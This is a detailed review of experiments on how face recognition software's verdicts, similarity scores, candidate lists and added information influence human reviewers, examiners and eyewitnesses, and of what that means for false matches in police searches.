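| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Same study, verdict and similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Same study, accuracy disclosed | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Same study, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| Same study, software errs on easy pairs | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
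| Same study, software errs on hard pairs | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Same study, poor software, accuracy disclosed | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Same study, poor software, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0 | 82.2 | 91.3 |
| Hua and colleagues, 10 seconds | 92.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Same study, 5 seconds | 92.3 | 65.5 | 79.3 |
| Same study, 2 seconds | 92.3 | 62.8 | 77.6 |

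Whenever the software was good, people did better with its help than without it, but worse than the software alone. In the 2024 study, each volunteer judged 40 pairs with the software's help, and the software was wrong on two of them. The average volunteer corrected 1.1 of the two wrong verdicts but overruled about 2.6 of the 38 right ones, adding more than twice as many errors as they removed.

Labels raised both accuracy and sensitivity in the 2022 experiments but left sensitivity unchanged in the Maryland study, because the Maryland labels were right only half the time and carried no information. Mostly correct labels push people towards "same" on same-person pairs and towards "different" on different-person pairs. This raises their measured sensitivity even if they have not become better at telling faces apart.

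A police reviewer also sees only the matches a search proposes, while the volunteers saw "same" and "different" verdicts equally often. Overruling a correct match loses the police a lead, which is less serious than arresting the wrong person, but overall accuracy counts the two errors equally. A police force might accept a reviewer who rejected one correct match in seven if the same caution removed most of the false ones. The volunteers, however, overruled correct verdicts while accepting wrong ones.

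All the volunteers were untrained members of the public or students. Their results may apply to shop staff, because supermarket cashiers in an earlier test did about as well as untrained people. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers also averaged no better than untrained volunteers, though individual officers' scores ranged from 57 to 95 percent correct. Trained forensic examiners are considerably better at matching faces, but none of these experiments tested them with labels.

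### Errors that most people would notice

A common argument for human review is that a person will catch the software's absurd mistakes, such as matching a man to a woman. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock gave one group software that made its errors on the easiest pairs. At least 89 percent of people had judged each of these pairs correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected the group to correct the obvious errors, follow the software on the other pairs and end up more accurate than the software.

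The volunteers scored 82.9 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the software alone. When the label was wrong, accuracy fell even on the easy pairs, though less than on hard ones. A second group, whose software made its errors on the hardest pairs, improved by about the same amount. People evidently caught some of the software's obvious errors, but they made too many of their own on other pairs to outperform it.

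The results with poor software are more encouraging. Software that was right on only 54.8 percent of pairs did not measurably lower people's accuracy, even when the volunteers had been told only that it would be right on "most" trials. The gain with the 92.9 percent software is what one would expect if volunteers had copied its verdict on a random 45 percent of pairs and judged the rest themselves. Copying the poor software at that rate would have lowered their accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points, but it fell by less than one.

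Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can roughly gauge how good the software is, perhaps because they notice its mistakes on easy pairs. Participants may instead have followed the software mainly on pairs where they would have been guessing, so that bad advice did little to reduce their accuracy. Either way, the software was visibly wrong nearly half the time, so the result does not show that people can spot a good system's rare mistakes.

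### Trust helps until the software is wrong

Before the second half of the 2024 experiment, Carragher and colleagues asked the volunteers whether they trusted the software to help them, and 130 of the 160 said yes. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 points among those who did not. The improvement was also larger among people who rated their trust in the software above their confidence in themselves.

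The same trust made people less likely to catch an error. Without help, both groups had judged about 78 percent of the critical pairs correctly. When the software gave the wrong verdict on such pairs, the trusting volunteers were right 53 percent of the time and the distrustful ones 67 percent. Each volunteer saw only two wrong verdicts, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that trust helped because the software was right on 95 percent of pairs. If most of an officer's candidates are false matches, the same trust would do harm.

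Trust also grew with use. Of the 30 people who distrusted the software at first, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. They got no feedback during the task, so they could not have known how often its verdicts had corrected or misled them. An officer who never hears which leads turned out to be wrong could come to trust a system in the same way.

In the same study, 74 of the 160 volunteers equalled or exceeded the software's 95 percent accuracy when they had its help, and 15 made no errors. They had already been better than the others at matching faces without help, averaging 85.7 percent against 79.2, which may be a reason to test people before choosing them as reviewers. But a perfect score on 40 fairly easy pairs is partly luck. Three volunteers had a perfect score without help, and all three then made one to three errors with the software's help.

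Although the volunteers knew that the software was right 95 percent of the time, their average prediction for their own score with its help was 81.5 percent. Only 12 expected to do better than the software. Many seem to have foreseen that they would overrule correct verdicts, as they went on to do.

### A similarity score instead of a verdict

In principle, reviewers could use a similarity score to judge which verdicts to doubt, because it shows how close the software came to the opposite answer. Carragher and Hancock tested this by adding a score between 0 and 1 to each verdict, with a threshold of 0.5. They gave the two wrong verdicts the scores closest to the threshold, 0.45 and 0.55, so the narrowest margins always indicated an error. Participants were 86.6 percent accurate with verdicts and scores, compared with 83.5 percent with verdicts alone, but the improvement from baseline did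 not differ significantly between the two experiments.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of displaying the software's output when different-person pairs are rare. Volunteers in London judged each of 160 pairs, saw the software's output for that pair, and judged it again. Only 16 pairs showed two different people. One group of 54 saw a score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software made no errors, and the volunteers knew that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in similar tests.

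Both groups became better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, by about the same amount, but nobody reached the software's 100 percent accuracy. The group that saw plain verdicts was more inclined to answer "same", even in the initial answers people gave before seeing the software's output for each pair. This tendency was already strong in the first quarter of the test. Seeing repeated "match" verdicts had apparently made people expect more of them.

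The paper recommends showing scores, but the plain verdict may not have caused people to lean towards "same". A third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without hearing of any software, leaned that way about as much as the verdict group did. It seems more likely that people lean towards "same" whenever most pairs match, and that seeing the score reduced this tendency somewhat. The groups were also in separate experiments, so chance differences between them could have affected the results.

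Volunteers who saw scores changed their confidence more when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close, while the verdict group changed its confidence about equally for every pair. Using scores this way would help a reviewer if the software's errors always had scores near the threshold. But an innocent lookalike from a gallery of millions may score well above it, and the score would then make the reviewer more confident in a false match. The experiment could not test this because it contained no wrong verdicts.

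The third group also rated how alike the two faces in each pair looked. Their ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.54 for same-person pairs and 0.43 for different-person pairs. Different-person pairs matter most for false matches, but there were only 16 of them, too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Both figures are close to the 0.5 assumed in the previous section's model of how much people's errors overlap with the software's.

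The volunteers' answers had no real consequences in any of these experiments. Mueller and colleagues think that border officials who know the consequences of letting an impostor through might lean less towards "same". A detective under pressure to solve a case might lean more towards it, and a laboratory task with a small fixed payment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Less time and harder faces

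Hua and colleagues tested whether people rely on the software more when they are rushed. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and the volunteers gave a first answer. They then saw the software's verdict, which was right on 92.3 percent of pairs, and answered without seeing the faces again. The verdict raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for faces shown for 2 seconds and by 12 points for faces shown for 10. People changed their answer on 17.7 percent of the pairs shown for 2 seconds and on 14.8 percent of those shown for 10.

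People's first answers were worse when they had less time, so they disagreed more often with the mostly correct software and had more occasion to change their minds. This could explain their extra reliance on the software even if haste did not make them more willing to defer to it. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

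The researchers expected rushed volunteers to accept more wrong verdicts as well. After a wrong verdict, the number of correct answers fell by 44 percent when faces were shown for 2 seconds, 45 percent at 5 seconds and 31 percent at 10 seconds. These differences were not significant, but the experiment included only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

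A rough estimate from the paper's counts is that volunteers switched their answer about half the time when they were wrong and the software was right, and about 40 percent of the time when they were right and the software was wrong. They therefore followed good advice only slightly more often than bad advice, even though they had recorded their own judgement first. They might have done better if they could have looked at the faces again, as an analyst can.

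How sure people were of their first answer made a much bigger difference. When the software's verdict was wrong, volunteers switched to it on 33 percent of the pairs where their first answer had been a guess, and on 7 percent of those where they had chosen "definitely". The figures for correct verdicts were almost the same, at 30 and 7 percent. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which correct verdicts helped most, and wrong ones did the most harm, on the hardest pairs. Hua and colleagues also describe an experiment in which labels shifted people's answers more when the people pictured wore surgical masks.

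Following the software on hard pairs is sensible if it remains accurate when people struggle, as it did here by design. Carragher and Hancock, for example, used fairly clear photographs taken from the front. A dark still from a shop camera is harder for both the software and the officer to match. The officer would then guess more often, and would depend most on the software when its verdict was least reliable.

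## Experiments in which people review candidate lists or false matches

Judging one labelled pair of faces at a time is more like working at a passport desk than doing a police search. A police analyst usually reviews a list of candidates, often with a score beside each face and sometimes with the person's criminal record. The order of the list, its length and the added information can all influence the analyst's decision.

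### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

Fingerprint examiners work with similar lists. An automated system compares a mark from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and returns the closest ones, ranked and scored. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking influences that decision, and published the results in a journal with two colleagues in 2012. The 23 examiners were all qualified to testify in court and made the comparisons during their normal work, without knowing they were in a study.

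The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality and produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each. They put the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last, or left it out. Different examiners received different versions of the same list, so the researchers could compare decisions about the same print in different positions. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. Each examiner had to reach a conclusion on each of the 2,400 candidate prints.

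The position of the matching print in the list affected whether examiners recognised it, particularly when they spent little time on the comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, they tended to choose a print from the top of the list, even in some lists where the right print was further down. Changing the scores had no clear effect. According to Stewart and Kukucka's (2025) summary of the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners also spent more time on whichever print came first.

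Favouring the top of the list makes some sense in ordinary work, because the software ranks the right print high more often than low. People also tend to prefer the first of several options even when the order is random. This habit is harmful when the right print is far down the list or missing from it.

The size of the database creates a separate problem. Dror and Wertheim point out that only a search of tens of millions of prints could have turned up a print as similar to the Madrid bomber's as Brandon Mayfield's. They argue that examiners need a new standard for how similar two prints must be to count as a match when one comes from such a search. Analysts who compare faces from a large gallery need such a standard for the same reason.

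### Passport staff with eight candidates

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on candidate lists from a real face search. The Australian Passport Office uses such searches to catch applicants who already have a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger's photo with an older photo of the applicant. They showed the eight faces in random order so that the ranking could not sway anyone.

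The participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant was not there. The review staff checked candidate lists as one of many steps in processing applications. The specialist examiners had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in suspected fraud cases.

| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
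| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50 percent, because half the lists did not include the applicant. That person would have missed every fraud but accused no strangers. The review staff, who had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years, did no better than the students. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent and had no clear relation to length of employment.

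The specialists picked the wrong face, the kind of error that matters most for wrongful arrests, much less often than the other groups, whether or not the applicant was in the list. They were about as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was missing when the applicant's photo was in the list. With only seven specialists, the size of their advantage is uncertain. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of training from natural ability, since people who are good at the work may be the ones who stay in it.

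The test was harder than a typical police case because two thirds of the applicants were children, teenagers or young adults, and the older photos of adults were almost ten years old on average. But in an earlier experiment with 36 students, who had no time limit for each list, only 45.1 percent of decisions on applicants in their forties were correct.

White and colleagues attribute the mistakes people made when the applicant was missing from the list to the software, which had searched a huge database for lookalikes. The age of the photos cannot explain these mistakes, because those lists contained no older photo of the applicant to recognise. Participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52.3 percent) than on white applicants (48.1 percent), although earlier studies with mostly white participants would have predicted the opposite. The researchers had not planned this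 comparison, but they suggest that the software may have had more people to choose from when it looked for white applicants' lookalikes, since about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

This test used an older generation of software, which put the right person among the first eight candidates about 90 percent of the time in a benchmark with 1.6 million mugshots. White and colleagues estimated that human errors would cut the accuracy of the whole system to about half of the accuracy measured in such benchmarks. Newer software, such as the system that the National Physical Laboratory tested, misses fewer culprits who are in the gallery, at least when the photographs are good. A larger share of the remaining errors must therefore come from the reviewer or from searches for people who are not in the gallery.

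Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and others as evidence that newer algorithms can make human review more difficult, as one would expect if they are better at finding lookalikes. Analysts who favour the top candidate are also right more often than before, since the top candidate is usually the culprit when the culprit is in the gallery. An analyst who has learned this habit from many successful searches may be poorly prepared for one in which the culprit is absent.

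### Longer lists

Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2018 study by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson as showing that longer candidate lists make people less accurate. One reason is that each additional stranger is another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 140, the chance of accepting at least one is about 6 percent on a list of eight strangers, about 30 percent on a list of 50, and about 82 percent on a list of 243, the length in the Williams case. The real increase should be less steep, because candidates further down the list look less like the culprit. But a shorter list may leave out a culprit whom the software ranked 42nd.

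The 30 percent figure is close to what Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) found with lists of 50 in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They modelled their experiment on the Italian police system, which searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Because Italian officers are sometimes told to ignore the percentages, the researchers showed them to some participants, hid them from others, and told a third group to ignore them. They also varied how many faces appeared on the screen at once.

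Each of the 180 untrained participants searched ten lists, studying a face for five seconds before each one. Five of the lists did not contain the face. Participants could click on any candidate to see it next to the original. The table shows how often they picked somebody from a list that did not contain the right person.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages shown | Percentages shown, with instruction to ignore them |
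|---|---|---|---|
| Several faces in a grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four faces in a column | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One face at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Averaged over the three columns, the grid produced the fewest false picks, and Naser and colleagues recommend it for police software. But the grid did better than showing one face at a time only when people saw percentages. People who saw one face at a time without percentages made the fewest false picks of all.

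The last row suggests that percentages can mislead people who see only one candidate at a time, and that telling them to ignore the numbers does not help. But with 20 people in each group, neither the overall effect of the percentages nor the difference in that effect between layouts was statistically significant. The task also depended partly on memory, because participants saw the original face again only if they clicked on a candidate. People who clicked more often were slightly less accurate, perhaps only because unsure people checked more.

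### Random scores and an invented criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka tested most directly how the information beside a face affects a reviewer's choice. They recruited 156 American adults online, told them they were comparing two face recognition programs, and excluded seven who guessed the real purpose. The remaining 149 acted as facial examiners in two robbery cases. In each case they saw a real surveillance image of the robber and three candidates whom the software had supposedly found. They rated how much each candidate looked like the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one of them or none.

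All the candidates were presumably innocent. The researchers had searched the internet for pictures similar to the camera images and, for each robber, had chosen the three that a group of students rated as most alike. Even these were only modest likenesses, with average ratings between 2.69 and 3.73.

In the first case, the software had supposedly given the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers assigned these at random, so each man had the top score for some participants and the lowest for others. In the second case, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a piece of personal information. One had convictions for similar crimes and had recently left prison on parole, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

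| Information beside the face | Average rating of resemblance | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The random scores changed how much people thought a candidate looked like the robber, with average ratings a full point apart on the seven-point scale between the highest and lowest scores. Yet the 110 people who picked somebody spread their choices almost evenly over the three candidates. With that many picks, the true share for the candidate with a score of 98 could be anywhere from about 26 to 43 percent, so the experiment rules out a large effect on choices but not a small one.

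The ratings changed but the picks did not, which is odd because one would expect people to pick the candidate they rated highest. The score on the screen may have influenced the rating they gave without changing how they saw the face. Dror and Wertheim's more general explanation is that a bias can change how someone weighs the evidence without changing their final decision. Some of the difference in ratings could also come from position, because the candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first and the one with 84 always appeared last.

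The criminal record had the opposite pattern. Its effect on the ratings was small, and the overall difference between the three kinds of information fell just short of statistical significance. But 43 of the 84 people who picked somebody chose the innocent man with the invented record. Among all participants, including those who picked nobody, 29 percent chose him, about twice the share who chose the man in prison (15 percent) or the Coast Guard veteran (13 percent).

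Twenty-two participants picked the man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when. In that case, his time in prison may have made him seem more likely to be guilty, when it should have cleared him.

The two cases do not allow a fair comparison between scores and criminal records. All the faces in the first case were white and all those in the second were Black, while 69 percent of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and bias tends to have more influence on difficult judgements. The criminal record may therefore have had a stronger effect because most participants were judging faces of another race. Each case also used only one robber and three candidates, so the results could partly reflect those particular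 pictures.

Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on an attention test that asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept everyone. They argue that inattentive participants would have weakened the effects, and that the closer lookalikes and longer lists in real searches would strengthen them. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. But a real analyst would presumably read the file more carefully, and might notice that the man in prison had an alibi.

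Neither case included the real robber, so every pick was an error, and the error rates of 74 and 57 percent look worse than they would in a mixture of searches. The experiment also could not measure whether the scores would have helped people find a guilty man. A real score is informative, and a reviewer who ignored it completely would miss some correct matches. A past conviction may make somebody a more likely suspect, but it does not make his face more like the robber's. If the analyst lets the conviction influence the comparison and the detective then counts it again as evidence, the case looks stronger than it is.

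In a 2006 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In another experiment, mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated picture of the culprit. They thought the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified looked most like the picture, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. A detective who compares the photographs only after a witness has picked someone could be misled in the same way.

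Scores have affected choices from a list less than the experiments with labelled pairs might suggest. Neither the fingerprint examiners nor the participants in the Italian and American experiments measurably changed whom they picked because of a score. One reason may be that a "same" label points to one of two answers, whereas every candidate on a list is presented as a possible match, and a score of 84 does not sound like a rejection. The list itself could encourage people to pick somebody, but none of these experiments compared it with the same faces shown without mentioning software.

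### Why stricter thresholds leave harder errors

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people catch false matches that pass thresholds of different strictness. Their 801 volunteers saw no scores or verdicts, so the results show how hard the faces themselves are to tell apart.

The researchers used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy to compare passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. They measured how often each algorithm gave a high score to photographs of two different people and sorted the pairs into three bands. From each band they took the three highest-scoring pairs, which were the hardest. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs from one algorithm and three pairs that showed the same person. The table gives the results for the different-person pairs, with the middle acceptance rate calculated from d′ and c.

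| How often two strangers score this high | Reviewers who said "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Raising the threshold removes the pairs with the lowest similarity scores. The few that remain are close lookalikes, and people also find many of them hard to tell apart. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) had predicted this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They point out that people may be much better at correcting the opposite error, when the software misses a genuine match because of a mask, an injury or a poor photograph. A person can see that a mask is covering half the face, but a false match between two similar-looking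 strangers has no such obvious explanation.

Stricter settings reduce the total number of false matches that get past reviewers, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that they can increase the risk in police work because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. A threshold that one in 1,000 pairs exceeds would produce about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the acceptance rates in the table would catch 91 percent of them and accept about 88. A threshold that one in 100,000 pairs exceeds would produce about ten, of which reviewers would catch 79 percent and accept about two. These figures are rough, partly because the experiment used only the hardest pairs in each band.

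A reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence when false matches are harder to spot. The volunteers said "same" to 67 percent of the pairs that showed one person. In the easiest band of false matches, they were about 8 times as likely to say "same" to a true match as to a false one, so that answer raises a 20 percent chance of a correct match to 66 percent. In the hardest band, this likelihood ratio is about 3, and the chance rises only to 44 percent.

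A police search of a large gallery belongs in the hardest band even if the force sets no threshold. Among a million strangers, about one should score above a level that only one pair in a million reaches, so the best lookalike would typically be at or beyond the top of the table's last row. Edakoth and colleagues had too few photographs to test pairs beyond that level, but they expect people to do even worse on them. They also expect similar problems with candidate lists, which they did not test.

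The same-person pairs were difficult too, because the researchers chose the ones with the lowest scores above the strictest setting. The algorithms still gave all of them higher scores than any different-person pair, while the volunteers rejected a third of the true matches and accepted up to a fifth of the false ones. This shows that an untrained person's impression may add little when the photographs are good, but not that the software is infallible, since the researchers selected the pairs by score.

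### Differences between algorithms

False matches from some of the four algorithms were harder to spot than those from others. In the hardest band, the published d′ and c values imply that reviewers accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 percent from the third and 29 percent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that people may do better with software that relies on different features from the ones they use, which fits the earlier argument about independent errors.

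They recommend that buyers consider this when they choose an algorithm. But there is little evidence for ranking particular algorithms, because each figure in the hardest band is based on three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the averages are precise for those three pairs, but a single pair of nearly identical faces could still make one algorithm look much worse than another.

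The combined results for all four algorithms are more reliable, and they agree with another test. The Glasgow Face Matching Test is a standard measure of how well people match unfamiliar faces, and people helped select the face pairs in a recent version. Average sensitivity is between 1.64 and 1.75 on that version, but it was 1.24 on the software's hardest false matches.

### Detection rates without a label

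In the hardest band, untrained volunteers caught about 80 percent of the false matches. Edakoth and colleagues see this as support for human review and think trained examiners would do better, as the specialists in the passport test did. But the volunteers did not know that software had matched any of the pairs, whereas a police reviewer normally knows this because the match is the reason for the review.

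The experiments with labelled pairs give a rough idea of what that knowledge could do. In Maryland, people accepted different-person pairs 6 percentage points more often when the pairs were wrongly labelled "same", an increase that would lower detection here from 79 to 73 percent. The 21-point increase in the second Kent experiment would lower it to 58 percent. Those experiments used other faces, so the increases here may differ. The effect could be larger on close lookalikes, since people followed the software more often when they were unsure. Easier faces would not remove the problem, because Carragher and Hancock found that a wrong verdict misled people even on pairs that almost everyone had judged correctly without one.

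The mix of nine different-person pairs and three same-person pairs probably also helped the volunteers by making them more willing to say "different". If they had been equally able but had not leaned towards either answer, they would have accepted about 27 percent of the hardest false matches instead of 21 percent. If they had leaned towards "same" as strongly as Ben, the invented reviewer from the first section, they would have accepted about 45 percent.

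Whether reviewers in practice lean towards caution or towards accepting a match depends on their work. An analyst who goes through 50 candidates, at most one of whom is the culprit, also sees mostly non-matches and may stay cautious. A shop employee who gets an alert only when a score passes the threshold, and who usually finds the alerts correct, has more reason to expect a match. The employee would also see the lookalikes who are hardest to reject, often in video of much lower quality than the passport-style photographs in the experiment.

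## Experiments on witnesses, photo arrays and lookalike suspects

The experiments on labelled pairs and candidate lists provide little evidence about what a witness, who works from memory, does when the police put the software's candidate in a photo array. Argueta and colleagues describe their experiment with lookalikes from three galleries as the first to test this, and they found little if any earlier work on photo arrays whose suspect came from a face search.

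There appears to be no experiment in which witnesses heard that software had found a suspect and then tried to pick the culprit from memory. The evidence is indirect and comes from older experiments on what the police say to witnesses, and from a recent one in which people learned what somebody else had decided about a face.

### Lookalikes from a real search

The students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment did not know that software had chosen any of the photos, so it measures only the effect of the lookalike. Each student held a photo of the "culprit" and sorted eight other photos into those that showed him and those that did not. They could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. Many real witnesses see a culprit's face for less time. After a short break, the students saw the six photos of the array one at a time and said yes or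 no to each.

The table shows whom they picked. The figure for the average filler is the share of picks that went to fillers, divided by five.

| Array contained | Picked the culprit or the lookalike | Picked the average filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 2.9% | 30.4% |
| Closest stranger among 500 images | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
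| Closest stranger among about 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

The strangers from the two smaller galleries attracted only slightly more picks than a filler did, while the stranger from the largest gallery attracted more than twice as many. This happened even though the fillers also resembled the culprit. The researchers had used the software to select the 21st to 25th closest strangers to the culprit in the gallery of 5,000. Fillers chosen only to fit a description would usually look less like the culprit, so the lookalike would stand out more.

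The 20.2 percent comes from only 21 picks. The researchers used the largest gallery only in the second half of the study, with new participants and two of the six culprits replaced. Picks of fillers also rose in those arrays, though not significantly, so the new students or faces may have led to more picks of every kind. That could explain some of the increase, but not why the lookalike gained so much more than the average filler. The pattern was the same when the researchers left out students who had changed their minds, with 6.7, 7.7 and 18.3 percent picking the lookalike.

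Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among students who picked somebody, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 was 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and the largest was statistically significant. These averages include students who picked a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalike alone. When the culprit was in the array, the average was 7.5, so confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

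### What the police say beforehand

Many witnesses pick somebody even when they are unsure. Kovera cites records of nearly 17,000 real witnesses. Almost 40 percent of those who made a pick chose a filler. How willing witnesses are to pick someone depends partly on what the police have told them.

In an experiment by Malpass and Devine (1981), which Kovera describes, a man vandalised equipment in front of about 350 students during a lecture. Within three days, 100 of them tried to identify him in a live lineup of five people. Half heard an instruction suggesting that he was in the lineup, and half heard that he might or might not be. When he was absent, 78 percent of those who heard the suggestive instruction picked somebody, compared with 33 percent of the others. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each percentage comes from about 25 people, so the true difference could be from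 about 20 to 70 percentage points.

A later meta-analysis of 22 studies with nearly 2,600 participants found the same effect (Steblay, 1997). When the culprit was not in the lineup, 60 percent of witnesses who had been told he might be absent answered correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who had not been told.

The standard warning that the culprit might not be among the photos does not fully undo an earlier suggestion that he is. In a study by Quinlivan and colleagues (2012), some witnesses heard this suggestion before they received the warning. The warning was less effective for them, and they were more confident in their picks, including the wrong ones.

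Telling a witness that face recognition software has found a suspect could work in the same way. The witness learns that a machine has matched somebody with the culprit, and presumably expects that person's photo to be in the array. The witness would then try to find the right photo instead of deciding whether any of them is right. This is an inference, which Kovera also makes about the security contractor in the Williams case, who heard about the search before receiving the warning.

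The effect could be smaller than the one Malpass and Devine measured, because a witness asked to look at photos probably assumes that the police already have a suspect, and because some people distrust face recognition. It could be larger for a witness who thinks the software rarely makes mistakes.

A witness who hears that there was a match still doesn't know which photo is the suspect's, so would probably be more likely to pick any face in the array. A lookalike would still face the largest part of the added risk. In the arrays with strangers from the largest gallery, about a third of all picks went to the lookalike. If he received the same share at the rates Malpass and Devine found, witnesses would pick him about 11 percent of the time after a neutral instruction and 25 percent of the time after a suggestive one. These figures are only an illustration because the two experiments were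 so different.

### An officer who knows which photo to pick

An officer who knows which photo shows the suspect can unintentionally reveal it to the witness. Greathouse and Kovera (2009) compared lineups run by administrators who knew who the suspect was with lineups run by administrators who did not. Witnesses picked the suspect more often when the administrator knew, but only if the witnesses had also heard a suggestive instruction and saw all the photos at once. When witnesses picked the suspect, the odds that they were correct were about twice as high if the administrator did not know who the suspect was.

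The additional picks seem to have come from witnesses who would otherwise have chosen a filler. A later review of many such experiments, by Kovera and Evelo (2017), found that some witnesses first pick a filler and then switch to the suspect, and that the influence works whether or not the suspect is guilty. A detective might lean forward when the witness looks at the suspect's photo, or ask her to look again after she has chosen a filler. In the 2009 experiment, neither witnesses nor administrators reported more pressure when the administrator knew which photo was the suspect's, so asking them afterwards would not reveal the problem.

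This matters for a suspect found by software because picking a filler reveals that a witness guessed. In the arrays with the largest gallery, 42 percent of the students chose a filler. If an officer's behaviour had moved a quarter of those picks to the lookalike, the share of students choosing him would have risen from 20 to about 31 percent.

The National Academies guide describes a case that involved no software but in which several of these problems occurred together. A victim and a passer-by identified Uriah Courtney, who spent eight years in prison for a sexual assault before DNA evidence cleared him. The officer who showed them the photos knew which one was Courtney's. The witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair. The victim first said Courtney's photo was "most similar" and put her confidence at 60 percent, but at the trial she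 said she was sure.

### Learning what someone else decided

In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested whether another person's verdict influences a judgement made from memory. In each trial, participants watched about five seconds of security camera video of a man walking down a corridor. They then read that a super-recogniser, someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had said the next photo did or did not match him, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. Finally, they saw the photo and decided whether it showed the same man. Photos of a different man always showed someone who looked similar to him.

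The researchers made up the verdicts, which were right half the time. About half of the 195 participants saw the videos in reasonable quality, and the rest saw them at a much lower resolution. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how often participants accepted the photo.

| Super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Right man, better video | Right man, poor video | Wrong man, better video | Wrong man, poor video |
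|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 83.5% | 83.5% | 19.8% | 28.5% |
| None | 83.7% | 81.2% | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| "No match" | 77.7% | 73.3% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People accepted the wrong man significantly more often after "match" than after "no match". Compared with no verdict, a false "match" raised the rate from about 21 to 24 percent over both kinds of video, which was not a significant increase. The increase was larger with the poor videos, as one would expect if people rely on others when their own memory is vague, but this difference could also be chance. "No match" had the clearer effect, making people reject both the right man and the wrong one more often.

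The averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7 whatever the verdict. Response bias (c) was −0.14 after "match", −0.07 without a verdict and 0.14 after "no match". The verdicts therefore changed how readily people accepted a face but had little effect on how well they told faces apart, as in the Maryland face-matching experiment.

Curley and colleagues also report that being good with faces did not protect people from the influence. The evidence for this is limited, because only one participant scored high enough on a standard face memory test to count as a super-recogniser. Test scores also did not correlate with overall accuracy, so the test may not have measured the ability the task required.

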